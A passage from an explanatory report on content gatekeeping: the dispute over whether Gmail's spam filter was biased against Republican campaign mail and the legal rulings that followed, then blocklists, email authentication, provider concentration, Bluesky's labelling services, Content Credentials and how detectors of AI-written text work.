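Untouched accounts on the same service got very similar results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. The age, gender and ethnicity of the accounts' invented owners made no difference. The share of Republican mail that Gmail marked as spam rose as the election approached, while the share of Democratic mail stayed below 15%. For both parties, Gmail tended to mark a larger share as spam in weeks when more mail arrived.

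Which service looks most lopsided depends on the measure. In *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Republican National Committee and two other party committees accused Gmail of marking Republican mail as spam at "more than an 820% higher rate". The rate was actually 8.2 times as high, or about 720% higher. Measured by the ratio of mail delivered to the inbox, however, Outlook was more lopsided than Gmail. It delivered 24.6% of Republican mail and only 4.2% of Democratic mail, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1, while Gmail's ratio in favour of Democrats was under 3 to 1. Gmail's gap in percentage points was still by far the largest, and it probably mattered more to the campaigns, since Outlook delivered little of either party's mail.

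None of these figures is a false positive rate, because calculating one would require knowing which messages the recipients wanted, and these accounts had no real owners. Every account had signed up for the mail, so none of it was spam by Spamhaus's definition, which depends on consent. Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and it is hard to say which messages someone who subscribed to 236 candidates from both parties would want.

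### Matching similar emails

The parties' emails might have differed in ways that a filter could reasonably penalise. Ideally, candidates from both parties would have sent identical messages, but the researchers couldn't arrange that. They used a statistical method called propensity score matching instead. For Gmail, it worked like this:

1. Measure features of each email that a spam filter might use.
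2. Use those features to estimate the probability that the email came from a Republican. This is its propensity score, Pr(*Z* = 1 | *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ), where *Z* is 1 for a Republican email and the *X*s are the features.
3. Pair each Republican email with the Democratic email whose score is closest, and discard it if no score is close enough.
4. Compare how often Gmail marked the paired emails from each party as spam.

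Two paired emails can still differ considerably, but the measured features should balance out across all the pairs. If they do, those features can't explain the remaining gap.

Iqbal and colleagues first matched emails on ten features of their form, including length, readability, capital letters, links and images. They then ran six comparisons that matched emails on words typical of particular topics. Gmail's gap between the parties stayed above 40 percentage points every time. It narrowed most in two of the topic comparisons. In those two, Gmail had marked almost every Republican email about South Carolina, its senator Lindsey Graham or the "radical left" as spam, and there were few Democratic emails on those subjects to match them.

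The researchers never matched on form and topic together, and they didn't match on the sender's reputation at all. Their only information about senders was the internet address of the server that sent each message. More than 80% of each party's mail came through four marketing companies. Both parties used Amazon SES and MailGun, but the other two companies were different for each party. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that a filter would penalise mail just for coming from such large companies, so they left the addresses out.

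That was a serious omission, because Gmail had been scoring the reputations of domains and links for years. Google has also said that its filtering depends partly on whether an ad agency sends clients' mail in large volumes and users often mark it as spam, according to Ars Technica's *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens “American freedoms”*.

A filter that ignores politics could still block far more of one party's mail than the other's. Suppose it blocks 80% of mail from senders with poor reputations and 5% of mail from everyone else. If four-fifths of one party's mail comes from senders with poor reputations, but only a twentieth of the other party's does, the filter will block 65% of the first party's mail and about 9% of the second's. Those rates are close to Gmail's, and matching the emails by their wording might not narrow the gap at all.

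The published version of the study, which the Republican committees attached to their complaint, acknowledges part of this problem. It adds that the researchers couldn't measure how much mail each campaign sent, how long it had been active or how many people had marked its messages as spam. It concludes that the sender's party "may play some role" in the filters' decisions.

### What a user could change

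The researchers used the other 12 accounts on each service to test how the filters responded to users' actions. In four accounts, they opened all the mail every day. In another four, they moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder every five days, and in the last four, they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. The table shows Gmail's response.

| What the account did | Republican mail marked as spam | Democratic mail marked as spam |
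|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Opened all mail | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Moved inbox mail to spam five times | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved spam to the inbox five times | 5.34% | 0% |

Outlook hardly responded when accounts moved mail out of the spam folder. Its spam rate fell by 8.3 percentage points for Republican mail and 5 for Democratic mail, and Yahoo's rates also changed little. So although Gmail had the widest gap between the parties, it was the easiest filter to correct. A Gmail user who wanted Republican mail could have received nearly all of it, but only by repeatedly checking the spam folder.

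The Republican National Committee and its allies argued that Gmail had ignored the wishes of people who opened their mail. But opening a message is weak evidence that someone wants more like it, since people also open mail that turns out to be junk. Their stronger objection was that voters shouldn't have to keep moving mail out of the spam folder. As Iqbal and colleagues point out, an undecided voter is unlikely to do this for either party.

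### User reports, links and spamtraps

Google says party affiliation plays no part in its filter and users' reports are central to it. The study supports this only in part. It shows that a user's own reports quickly change how Gmail treats that user's mail, but it does not show that other people's reports caused the gap in the untouched accounts. Iqbal and colleagues thought this was possible but had no access to those reports.

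The committees could conceive of only two explanations, that Gmail's filter was much worse than its competitors' or that Google was deliberately helping Democrats. They were right that the difference between Gmail and other services needs explaining. If Republican mail were just more like spam, Outlook and Yahoo would probably have blocked more of it too. But when filters weigh evidence differently and learn from different users, one can easily block more Republican mail and another more Democratic mail without anyone intending it.

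The Federal Election Commission's *MUR 7991* (2023) summarises Google's objections to the study. One was that the researchers had used only 34 Gmail accounts when Gmail had 1.5 billion users. The small sample matters little for the untouched accounts, because their results were so similar. Google's stronger objection was that the study had not examined whether senders were authenticated or how other users had responded to their mail.

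The Republican National Committee (RNC) ran a more revealing test, described in the Eastern District of California's *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023). The RNC sent two versions of an email that differed only in their links, which led to different variants of its donation page. One version reached inboxes at a normal rate, while nearly all copies of the other went to spam.

This test isolates a cause much better than matching does, because the committee controlled what differed between the messages. If Gmail had been blocking mail because it came from the RNC or because of its political content, it should have blocked both versions. The RNC's lawyer conceded this in court. The links are probably the cause, since a bad link can be enough to get a message blocked. But the test doesn't show why one link had a worse reputation than the other, so it can't rule out an unfair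 decision about the link.

WinRed is the main Republican fundraising platform, and ActBlue is its Democratic counterpart. In August 2025 the New York Post reported on a memo in which Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, complained that Gmail was flagging WinRed's links as suspicious but not ActBlue's. Krebs on Security (2025) then asked two organisations that run spamtraps, email addresses that no real person uses, what they were seeing.

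Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company, reported that emails from WinRed hit its spam traps far more often than emails from ActBlue, and that WinRed's hits rose nearly fourfold in the last week of July 2025. SURBL, which publishes a blocklist of suspicious domains, saw the same pattern. Its chief executive thought the senders had bought address lists or harvested addresses from the web. When SURBL suggested likely causes to WinRed, WinRed reportedly replied only that SURBL was interfering with US elections. WinRed did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

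Nobody reads the mail that spamtraps receive, so recipients' politics can't affect the count. The spamtraps also provide evidence from outside Google that WinRed's mail was reaching people who hadn't asked for it. But the comparison doesn't adjust for how much mail each platform sent, and a platform that sends more will usually hit more traps. It also doesn't show how much Gmail relied on such signals, or what campaigns were doing in 2020. Krebs on Security wrongly attributes the 2022 study to political consultants. It also goes too far in calling the study "debunked", because the spamtraps suggest a cause for unequal filtering but don't contradict the study's measurements.

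Many campaigns use the same fundraising platform. If some of them buy address lists and give the platform's links a bad reputation, the filter may also send careful campaigns' mail to spam. That would be unfair even if the filter treated every platform the same.

### What the agencies and courts decided

In January 2023, the Federal Election Commission found no reason to believe that Google's filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Democratic candidates. A contribution must be made to influence an election, and Google had credibly shown that it ran the filter for commercial reasons. The commission reached this conclusion even assuming the study was sound. It also noted that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why the study found such a large difference.

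By then the RNC had sued. It announced the case in October 2022, alleging that Google had sent crucial end-of-month emails to spam for ten months in a row, as Fortune (2022) reported. According to the committee's complaint, the share of its mail reaching Gmail inboxes collapsed near the end of each month, its best time for fundraising. Google suggested the cause might be too many emails, a fault in the committee's authentication or users' spam reports building up over the month. The RNC's own contractors disputed these explanations. Google gave the committee training in August 2022, which improved its delivery generally but didn't stop the monthly collapse.

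Much of the case depended on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of which protects online services from liability when they act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable. In August 2023 the Eastern District of California held that marketing email could count as objectionable even if the recipients had once signed up for it. The remaining question was whether Google had acted in good faith.

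The judge called it a close case but found only speculation that Google had acted out of political hostility. The researchers who ran the study had said they had no reason to believe that the services created the differences deliberately. The judge thought users' reports were a more plausible cause of the gap and considered Google's efforts to help the RNC inconsistent with bad faith. The court dismissed the case but let the RNC try again on some of its claims.

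The RNC returned with a new allegation that the end-of-month problem had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail. In July 2024 the same judge ruled that this timing, together with the lack of a clear explanation, made bad faith plausible enough that Section 230 did not bar the case at that stage. The judge still dismissed the claims because the alleged conduct did not break any of the laws the RNC relied on. Goldman, in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, quotes the judge's remark that the allegations, if true, were "certainly concerning".

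Timing alone is weak evidence. The RNC also said it had aimed its mail at people who had engaged with it more recently and more often, which could itself have improved delivery. Goldman, a law professor, objected that spammers can always invent a story of bad faith and tie up an email provider in expensive litigation. That is a real danger, but requiring internal evidence to avoid an early dismissal is hard on honest senders, because the company holds that evidence and usually doesn't have to produce it until after that stage.

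On 28 August 2025, while an appeal was pending, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, warned that filtering similar messages differently for partisan ends might be unfair or deceptive to consumers. It relied on press reports, public comments and the existing lawsuit. It also cited company executives' reaction to Donald Trump's election in 2016, which might suggest a motive but is not evidence of how the filter worked. The letter threatened a possible investigation but did not find that Google had broken the law.

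On 16 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. Several of the RNC's claims failed because it had said it was not a Gmail user. It therefore had no special relationship with Google of the kind that California's law on carriers requires, and it lacked standing under the state's civil rights law. The court also worried that giving email providers a legal duty to senders could discourage useful spam filtering. The RNC's statement that the problem had ended in October 2022 had helped it overcome Section 230, but it also prevented the RNC from getting an order against future misconduct.

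| Decision | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission, January 2023 | Google's filter was not an illegal campaign contribution | Why the study found a gap |
| District court, August 2023 | Section 230 protected Google on the facts alleged | Whether the RNC could allege better evidence of bad faith |
| District court, July 2024 | Section 230 did not bar the amended case at that stage, but its claims failed | Whether Google had actually acted in bad faith |
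| Ninth Circuit, January 2026 | The RNC had no valid claim under the California laws it cited | Section 230, and whether the filter was biased |

Google said in 2025 that the commission and a federal court had dismissed these "old claims", according to Campaigns & Elections' *GOP Campaign Committees Ask FTC to Investigate Gmail for Bias*. That was true, but neither had cleared the filter of bias. The courts asked whether the RNC would have a case if its allegations were true, so they didn't have to examine how the filter worked. The Ninth Circuit's decision is also not a precedent. It only assumed, for the sake of argument, that Gmail might be a carrier, and it didn't consider what a Gmail user might claim.

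### Exceptions and simpler rules

Google has twice responded to the complaints with a programme for political senders. The first was a pilot that let participating campaigns avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering. According to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*, it ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023. When the RNC sued, Google pointed out that the committee had never joined the pilot.

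In August 2026, Google announced a new version of its verified sender programme for political campaigns, to begin on 8 September, in time for the midterm elections. Campaigns must verify their identity, authenticate their mail and keep their average complaint rate below 0.3% over 14 days, according to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the programme lets campaigns avoid the spam filter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes an easier way around the filter, and Engadget's *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* also says campaigns can avoid it. But Cocito's *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (2026), written for the campaign software company NGP VAN, tells clients that the programme neither bypasses the filter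 nor guarantees a place in the inbox.

The complaint limit at least gives campaigns a figure they can check. A campaign that sends a million messages can have up to 3,000 complaints, no matter how much its other recipients like the mail. But opponents could subscribe to a campaign's list to report its messages, much as spammers have used false reports to influence filters. Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail’s Spam Filters* says that any candidate, party or political action committee can apply, so the limit applies to both parties, but campaigns whose mail attracts more hostile subscribers will find it harder to meet.

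Republican fundraisers have also objected to Apple's filters. In 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee forecast that it would lose donations because of a new iPhone filter for texts from unknown senders. Accounts conflict on exactly how the setting worked, but its basic test was whether the user knew the sender. That rule does not depend on party, but whichever party raised more money by texting strangers would lose more donations. Even an accurate forecast of losses would therefore not show that Apple had favoured the other party.

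### Why unequal outcomes are not enough

Goldman (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* that all spam filters are "biased" because their purpose is to treat some mail worse than other mail. That is true, but a filter can be biased in this sense without making more mistakes with one party's mail than with the other's. Even if it blocks more of one party's mail, it isn't necessarily making more mistakes, because that party may send more mail that recipients don't want.

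The same problem would arise with an AI gatekeeper that judges authenticity. Suppose it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, whoever shares them. If 10% of the items shared by one party's supporters are fake, compared with 1% for the other party's, it will flag 10.4% of the first group's items and 1.9% of the second's. The first group could complain that the gatekeeper flags its items more than five times as often, even though a genuine item is equally likely to be flagged whichever side shares it.

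Forcing the rates to be equal would make the gatekeeper less fair. It would have to flag 10.4% of the second group's items, or 104 in every 1,000. At most 10 of those could be fake, so at least 94 would be genuine. So comparing the two groups' rates doesn't prove that a filter is fair or biased.

A better test would ask real subscribers which campaign emails they wanted, then compare how often the filter blocked those emails for each party. Google could also let independent researchers compare emails from senders with similar complaint rates. Even that comparison would miss unfairness caused by the complaints themselves. If users are quicker to report mail from a party they dislike, a filter that learns from everyone's reports may block that party's mail for people who want it.

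The owner of an AI gatekeeper could more easily run the experiment that Iqbal and colleagues thought ideal but couldn't arrange. The owner could give the gatekeeper many pairs of messages that were identical except for the sender's party. If its judgments consistently differed within pairs, the gatekeeper would be responding to the party itself. If they didn't, it might still penalise one party through something else, such as the fundraising platform that party's campaigns share.

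## Blocklists and sender rules: how a few providers came to decide delivery

Google's filter matters so much to American campaigns because Gmail serves three-quarters of American email users, according to IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*. But anyone who owns a domain can run a mail server for it and decide what that server accepts, and as recently as 2016 nearly half of the most popular domains with mail did so. Server operators first shared lists of bad senders, and the largest providers later added their own reputation scores and rules.

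### Shared blocklists

A blocklist lets a mail server judge a sender before reading a word of the message. Suppose a server with the internet address 192.0.2.25 connects to deliver mail:

1. The receiving server reverses the four numbers and puts them in front of the list's domain, which gives a name such as 25.2.0.192.blocklist.example.
2. It looks up that name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers also use to find websites.
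3. If the address is on the list, the lookup returns a code, which can also indicate the reason for the listing. Otherwise the lookup finds nothing.
4. The receiving server refuses the mail, adds points to its spam score or treats it normally.

A blocklist's operator decides which addresses to list, using evidence that ranges from spamtrap hits to an investigator's file on a known spammer. The mail server's operator decides whether to use the list and what to do with mail from a listed address, and can drop a list that seems too aggressive by editing a configuration file. Senders have no say in either decision, and few recipients know about them.

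How a sender gets off a blocklist depends on who runs it. Some automated lists drop an address after a period without spam or when the sender fills in a form. Spamhaus requires the internet provider responsible for an address to deal with the spammer and then request removal from its main list of spam sources. This puts pressure on providers that would rather keep the spammer as a paying customer, but an innocent customer in the same range of addresses also has to wait for the provider to act.

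### e360 Insight sues Spamhaus

A sender can also go to court. Spamhaus repeatedly listed addresses associated with e360 Insight, a Chicago email marketing company, and in 2006 e360 sued Spamhaus for defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus (2011) describes e360's owner, David Linhardt, as a spam sender.

Spamhaus, based in Britain, began to defend the case and then withdrew. The court therefore entered a default judgment, accepting e360's allegations without testing them. It awarded e360 $11,715,000 and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing the company. e360 also asked for the suspension of Spamhaus's domain name, which would have broken the lookups of every server that relied on the lists, but the judge refused.

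In 2007 an appeals court set aside both the award and the order. Leyden's *Court junks $11m judgment against Spamhaus* reports that the only evidence for the losses was a sworn statement by Linhardt. The lower court then awarded $27,002, according to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). On the second appeal, Judge Hamilton sent the case back with instructions to award three dollars (*e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011). Balasubramani's *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus* reports that another judge on the panel had called the case "totally irresponsible litigation" at the hearing.

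No court decided whether e360 sent spam, because Spamhaus had defaulted, so the case offers little guidance on when a listing is unlawful. But it shows that one sender, relying on one sworn statement, could get a court order that, at least formally, changed what thousands of mail servers would accept for about a year.

### AOL's certified mail

In early 2006 AOL, then one of the largest mailbox providers in the United States, announced that approved senders could pay to bypass its filters. Goodmail Systems would vet the senders and charge them between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message. AOL would deliver the mail with its images and links intact and mark it as certified.

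At those prices, sending a newsletter to a million AOL subscribers would cost between $2,500 and $10,000. The Storm network's pharmacy spam earned about $8 per million messages, so even the lowest price would have made it unprofitable. But a charity would pay the same price to send a newsletter its readers had asked for.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the campaign group MoveOn led a coalition called DearAOL against the plan. Their best argument was that if AOL earned money whenever a sender paid to avoid the filter, it would have less reason to keep the free route working well. AOL replied that the scheme was voluntary and that it would treat ordinary mail the same as before. It also offered nonprofits a free alternative.

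In April, AOL's filter began rejecting messages that linked to the campaign's website. AOL blamed a software fault that had also affected other links. That may well have been true, but the campaigners could not check this. Goodmail closed in 2011. By then the large providers were moving towards a less expensive requirement, that senders prove which domain their mail came from.

### Three checks on one message

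An email has two sender addresses. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) distinguishes the return address on the "envelope", which mail servers use, from the From line, which the recipient sees. The basic mail protocol verifies neither, so a sender can forge both.

Suppose a supplier that owns harbourpaper.example sends an invoice through an online accounting service:

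1. **SPF.** The recipient's provider takes the domain from the envelope and looks up its SPF record in DNS. The record lists the servers that may send mail for harbourpaper.example. If the accounting service's server is on the list, SPF passes.
2. **DKIM.** The accounting service has added a digital signature that names the supplier's domain. The provider fetches that domain's public key from DNS and checks the signature. If DKIM passes, someone with the matching private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since.
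3. **DMARC.** The provider compares the domain in the From line with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. At least one has to match. If neither does, the supplier's DMARC record tells the provider what the supplier wants done: nothing ("none"), put the message in the spam folder ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject").

The third check is necessary because a forger can pass the first two with a domain they own. They put that domain on the envelope, authorise their own server to send for it, and write the supplier's address in the From line. SPF passes, but for a domain the recipient never sees.

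| The invoice | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the supplier, through its accounting service | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The same invoice, forwarded automatically from the buyer's old address | Usually fail | Usually pass | Usually pass | Yes |
| From a forger who puts the supplier's domain in the From line | Pass, for the forger's domain | No signature | Fail | No |
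| From a forger who has registered harbour-paper.example | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| From a thief who has the supplier's password | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

Passing authentication proves that the domain in the From line authorised the message, but not that the domain belongs to the company the reader has in mind, that the right person sent it or that the bank details are correct. The fraudulent German payment reminder of August 2026 passed authentication for its sending domain, as did the fourth invoice in the table.

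The checks are still very useful. They stop a forger from using the supplier's exact address, provided the supplier has asked for "reject" and the recipient's provider complies. They also let providers tie a sender's reputation reliably to its domain, since a spammer can no longer exploit the good reputation of somebody else's domain.

### From good practice to a condition of delivery

Google and Yahoo made these checks compulsory for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. These senders must set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, keep spam complaints below 0.3%, and let people leave a marketing list with one click.

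Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with the same threshold for mail to Outlook.com. Its notice to senders still describes non-compliant mail going to the junk folder at first, with refusals to come "shortly". Suped, a company that sells DMARC services, reports in *What are the new Microsoft email sender requirements and observed enforcement bounces?* (2025) that the refusals have begun, and that SPF and DKIM must both pass, whereas DMARC itself needs only one of them.

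That difference affects legitimate mail. In May, Georgopoulos (2026) posted a refusal notice from Microsoft in *email bouncing back to trusted recipient*. The message had passed SPF and DMARC and failed only DKIM. Forwarding causes the opposite problem, an SPF failure, because the forwarding server is not on the original sender's SPF list. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a customer complained that a ticket seller's verification email had never reached them through a forwarding address they had used for more than 20 years. They blamed the new rules, which is plausible but only a guess.

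All three companies accept a DMARC record with the policy "none". Microsoft said it wanted to move towards stricter authentication without major disruption. It had not yet extended the rules to business customers because their complicated mail systems can break DMARC. This caution protected legitimate mail, but it let senders comply without protecting anyone. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (July 2026) found DMARC records on 458,467 of the million most popular domains, and only 46.9% of these asked receivers to quarantine or refuse all failing mail. About a fifth had the same bare record, with the policy "none" and no address for reports, so the owners would not hear about forgeries.

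For a weekend in November 2026, the same bare record was enough to get mail past Outlook.com's faulty filter, which treated it as evidence that the sender was trustworthy. Heaton explains that the record doesn't change how other mail services treat the domain. A forger can add one to a newly registered domain in minutes.

Recipients also weaken the checks by making exceptions to them. According to Microsoft's own figure, cited in SMTPedia's report *Microsoft*, customers' exceptions applied to 63% of emails impersonating business services in September 2026. Administrators usually add these exceptions to let through legitimate mail that fails the checks, but forgers benefit from them too.

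### How concentrated email is

Researchers disagree widely about how much of the world's email the largest providers handle, mainly because they count different things. Ruohonen (2020) counted popular domains in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery*, and Berezin later did the same. DNSArchive's *State of Email DNS 2026* covers 30 million DNS zones, most of them obscure. In *From Diversity to Dominance*, Seijsener (2025) compared five European countries' domains. Li, Lu and colleagues followed actual messages in *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*.

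| What they counted | Share of the largest providers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Popular domains, 2019 | Google and Microsoft, about 24% | Ruohonen |
| Popular domains, July 2026 | Google 21.8%, Microsoft 16.8% | Berezin |
| Domains in 30 million zones, 2026 | Google and Microsoft, about a quarter | DNSArchive |
| Domains in five European countries, 2025 | The top five hosts, from 29.1% (Slovakia) to 70.1% (Estonia) | Seijsener |
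| Emails passing through intermediate servers, 2024 | outlook.com, 66.4% | Li and colleagues |

The share of popular domains that run their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. The decline is clearer than the exact share. Even the 22.4% may be too high, because Berezin identified providers by the names of their servers. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company whose mail server has the company's own name but belongs to Google.

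Local hosts remain strong in Europe, where the leading host in each of Seijsener's five countries was domestic. But Microsoft's share nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025 in the three countries with complete data. Patringenaru (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, notes that China and Russia are exceptions to the dominance of the two American companies.

Counting domains understates the power of the big filters. Gmail.com has well over a billion users but counts once, the same as a domain with one unused mailbox. Li and colleagues' figure overstates that power. They used mail received by a Chinese provider and kept only messages with a complete record of intermediate servers, about 4% of the original 2.4 billion. They also measured who relays mail, rather than who decides whether to deliver it. Nobody has published a good count of mailboxes by filter, the figure senders would most like to have.

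### The sender's side

Senders can look up a Spamhaus listing, but large providers keep their own scores secret. A sender may also have no contract with the provider. Spam Resource noted that the lack of a contract was one of the Republican National Committee's difficulties in its suit against Google.

Microsoft's *Remove yourself from the blocked senders list* (2024) directs senders with banned addresses to an online portal where they can appeal, and Outlook.com has a separate form. Berezin says this form sometimes works for small senders, but others get no reply or a stock one. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for fewer than ten family domains, replied to Berezin that Gmail usually marks his mail as spam and Hotmail claims he is on a blocklist. He hesitates to adopt a stricter DMARC policy in case it makes matters worse.

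Companies have similar trouble. Gmail sent mail from OutVoice, a firm with four employees, to spam and sometimes added phishing warnings. Its founder told IBM that the only recourse seemed to be "filling out a Google form and literally just screaming into the void". In early 2026, Outlook.com rejected invoices and login emails from several networks. Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules* describes one company that checked its standing with Microsoft and found nothing wrong. Microsoft acknowledged a problem with certain addresses and asked senders to keep submitting tickets.

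These stories come from people with a grievance. Small senders whose mail arrives have no reason to write about it, and some who complain probably had an infected computer on their network without knowing it. Still, in all of the stories, the sender could not find out why their mail was filtered.

Alaa's *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* reports that, according to Validity, the share of mail reaching Gmail's inbox fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026. A fall of that size deserves attention, but Validity sells tools for getting marketing mail delivered, so it benefits when senders worry. The figure also doesn't show whether recipients wanted the missing mail, since the share would fall even if Gmail had simply become better at catching unwanted marketing.

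### Common rules and common failures

The case for concentration is strong. A large provider can learn quickly from pooled reports and impose a rule that benefits everyone. For years domain owners had little reason to set up authentication, because few receivers required it. After Google began requiring it, the company reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated mail to Gmail users. The figure doesn't measure forgery, since spammers can authenticate their own domains, but asking senders to authenticate voluntarily would never have achieved such a drop.

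When a few providers decide delivery, one mistake or one policy affects everyone at once. Forgers can also exploit shared systems. In a campaign that began around January 2024, attackers sent forged mail through Microsoft's servers to a security company's servers, which accepted anything from Microsoft's addresses. Those servers then sent the mail on as if the impersonated companies had authorized it. Li and colleagues cite an average of 3 million such emails a day.

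*Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling* describes another case, in which a forger exploits two mail servers' disagreement about where a message ends to hide a second message inside the first. The study found 19 public email services and 1,577 private ones still vulnerable. Shared SPF records made the problem worse, because when thousands of domains authorise the same provider's servers, a flaw in that provider can let a forger pose as any of those domains.

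An AI gatekeeper that trusted a message because it passed authentication would have all of these flaws. It would do better to treat passing authentication as one fact among several, and to keep a record of which domain each supplier has used before.

### Choosing among filters on Bluesky

People could keep the advantages of shared filters without giving one company the last word if they could choose whose judgments to use. Besides denying spammers the single target that worried Graham, a choice among filters would help someone who disagrees with a provider's decisions but doesn't want to move to another provider. Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, has tried this with its moderation since 2024:

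1. Anyone can set up a labelling service, which is an account that publishes a moderation policy.
2. The service attaches short labels to posts, profiles or whole accounts.
3. Users subscribe to the services they like and choose what each label should do, such as hide a post or cover it with a warning.
4. A component called the App View, which assembles what people see in the app, collects the labels and carries out those choices.

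*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) calls this a "stackable" approach, because the independent services sit on top of Bluesky's own. Bluesky opened the system to outsiders on 15 March 2024, and 62 accounts had announced themselves as labelling services by 1 May, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). Outsiders can count the services and their labels, but not the people who use them, because subscriptions are part of each user's private settings.

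The services are not fully independent because they all need the App View to enforce their labels, as *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) explains. The App View also has to store every label from every known service, so each new service adds to its storage load. Users of the official app can't switch off Bluesky's own moderation.

In April 2025 Bluesky used its labelling system to hide accounts from users in Turkey at the government's request. The official app applied the labels according to the user's location, and users could not unsubscribe from them. The open design let people in Turkey get around this censorship by using other apps that ignored the labels, but only if they knew to switch.

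Using several filters also increases the number of genuine posts hidden by mistake. If five services each wrongly label 1% of genuine posts, and their errors are independent, someone who hides everything that any of them labels will lose 4.9% of genuine posts. Requiring at least two services to agree would cut that to about 0.1%, but would let through any fake that only one service labelled.

Giving people a choice of filters is harder for email than for Bluesky, where posts are public and any service can read and label them without permission. An independent mail filter would have to see its users' private messages or run on their own devices. An AI gatekeeper has the same problem with private messages, but people could easily let it subscribe to several outside services that judge public news and video.

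### What a provenance label would prove

Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC among others, do for media roughly what DKIM does for mail. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Anyone can check the signature to see whether the file has changed since.

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key vouched for that file and that record. If the key belongs to a known news agency, the signature is good evidence that the picture came from the agency. But a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a fake displayed on a good screen. And a forger can sign a fake under a name that resembles the agency's, just as anyone can register harbour-paper.example.

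Software that checks credentials relies on a list of recognised certificate authorities, so a freelance photographer whose certificate comes from elsewhere may appear as an unknown source. Whoever decides which authorities to list would have power much like Spamhaus's and would need a workable appeals process.

Missing credentials are very weak evidence of a fake while most genuine media have none. If 2% of genuine photographs carry credentials and no fakes do, their absence multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. If 90% of genuine photographs carried them, it would multiply the odds by 10. A gatekeeper that treated pictures without credentials as suspect too early would repeat Outlook.com's error of November 2026, mainly harming people with old cameras or with apps that strip credentials out.

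Forgers can also attack the signing device. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken, using its multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for the camera, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

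## Detectors of AI-written text and faked media

Most photographs, recordings and messages carry no signed record of their origin, so an AI gatekeeper would often have to judge authenticity from the content alone. Companies already sell software that does this. Schools use it to check essays, journals to screen manuscripts, and journalists to examine suspicious videos. These detectors are the first widely used filters that try to judge from the content whether it is authentic.

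### How the detectors work

Some detectors learn from examples, as Graham's spam filter did. The developer collects human and AI writing and trains a neural network to tell them apart. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tested both. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the network wrongly flags as AI and retrain it on them.

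Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and AI-written text tends to stick to likely words. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th word. If every word had a probability of .5, the perplexity would be 2, and if each had a probability of .05, it would be 20. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. GPTZero also uses how much the predictability varies across the text. This method can mistake the writing of people with a small vocabulary for AI text, because they write predictably too.

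A watermark check looks for a pattern that an AI company deliberately adds to its model's output. In one common design, software uses each word to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model towards choosing a green word next. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the secret rule can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be green, give or take about 7. A count of 140 would occur by chance in fewer than one text in ten million. False alarms are therefore extremely rare, but the check misses text from any model without the watermark, and rewording gradually erases the pattern.

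Most detectors of faked images, voices and video are also trained classifiers. Some audio detectors work on the raw sound wave, and some video detectors look for unnatural changes between frames. One method for images measures how closely an AI image generator can reconstruct a picture, because generators tend to reproduce AI-made pictures more accurately than real ones.

### Non-native writers and the detectors of 2023

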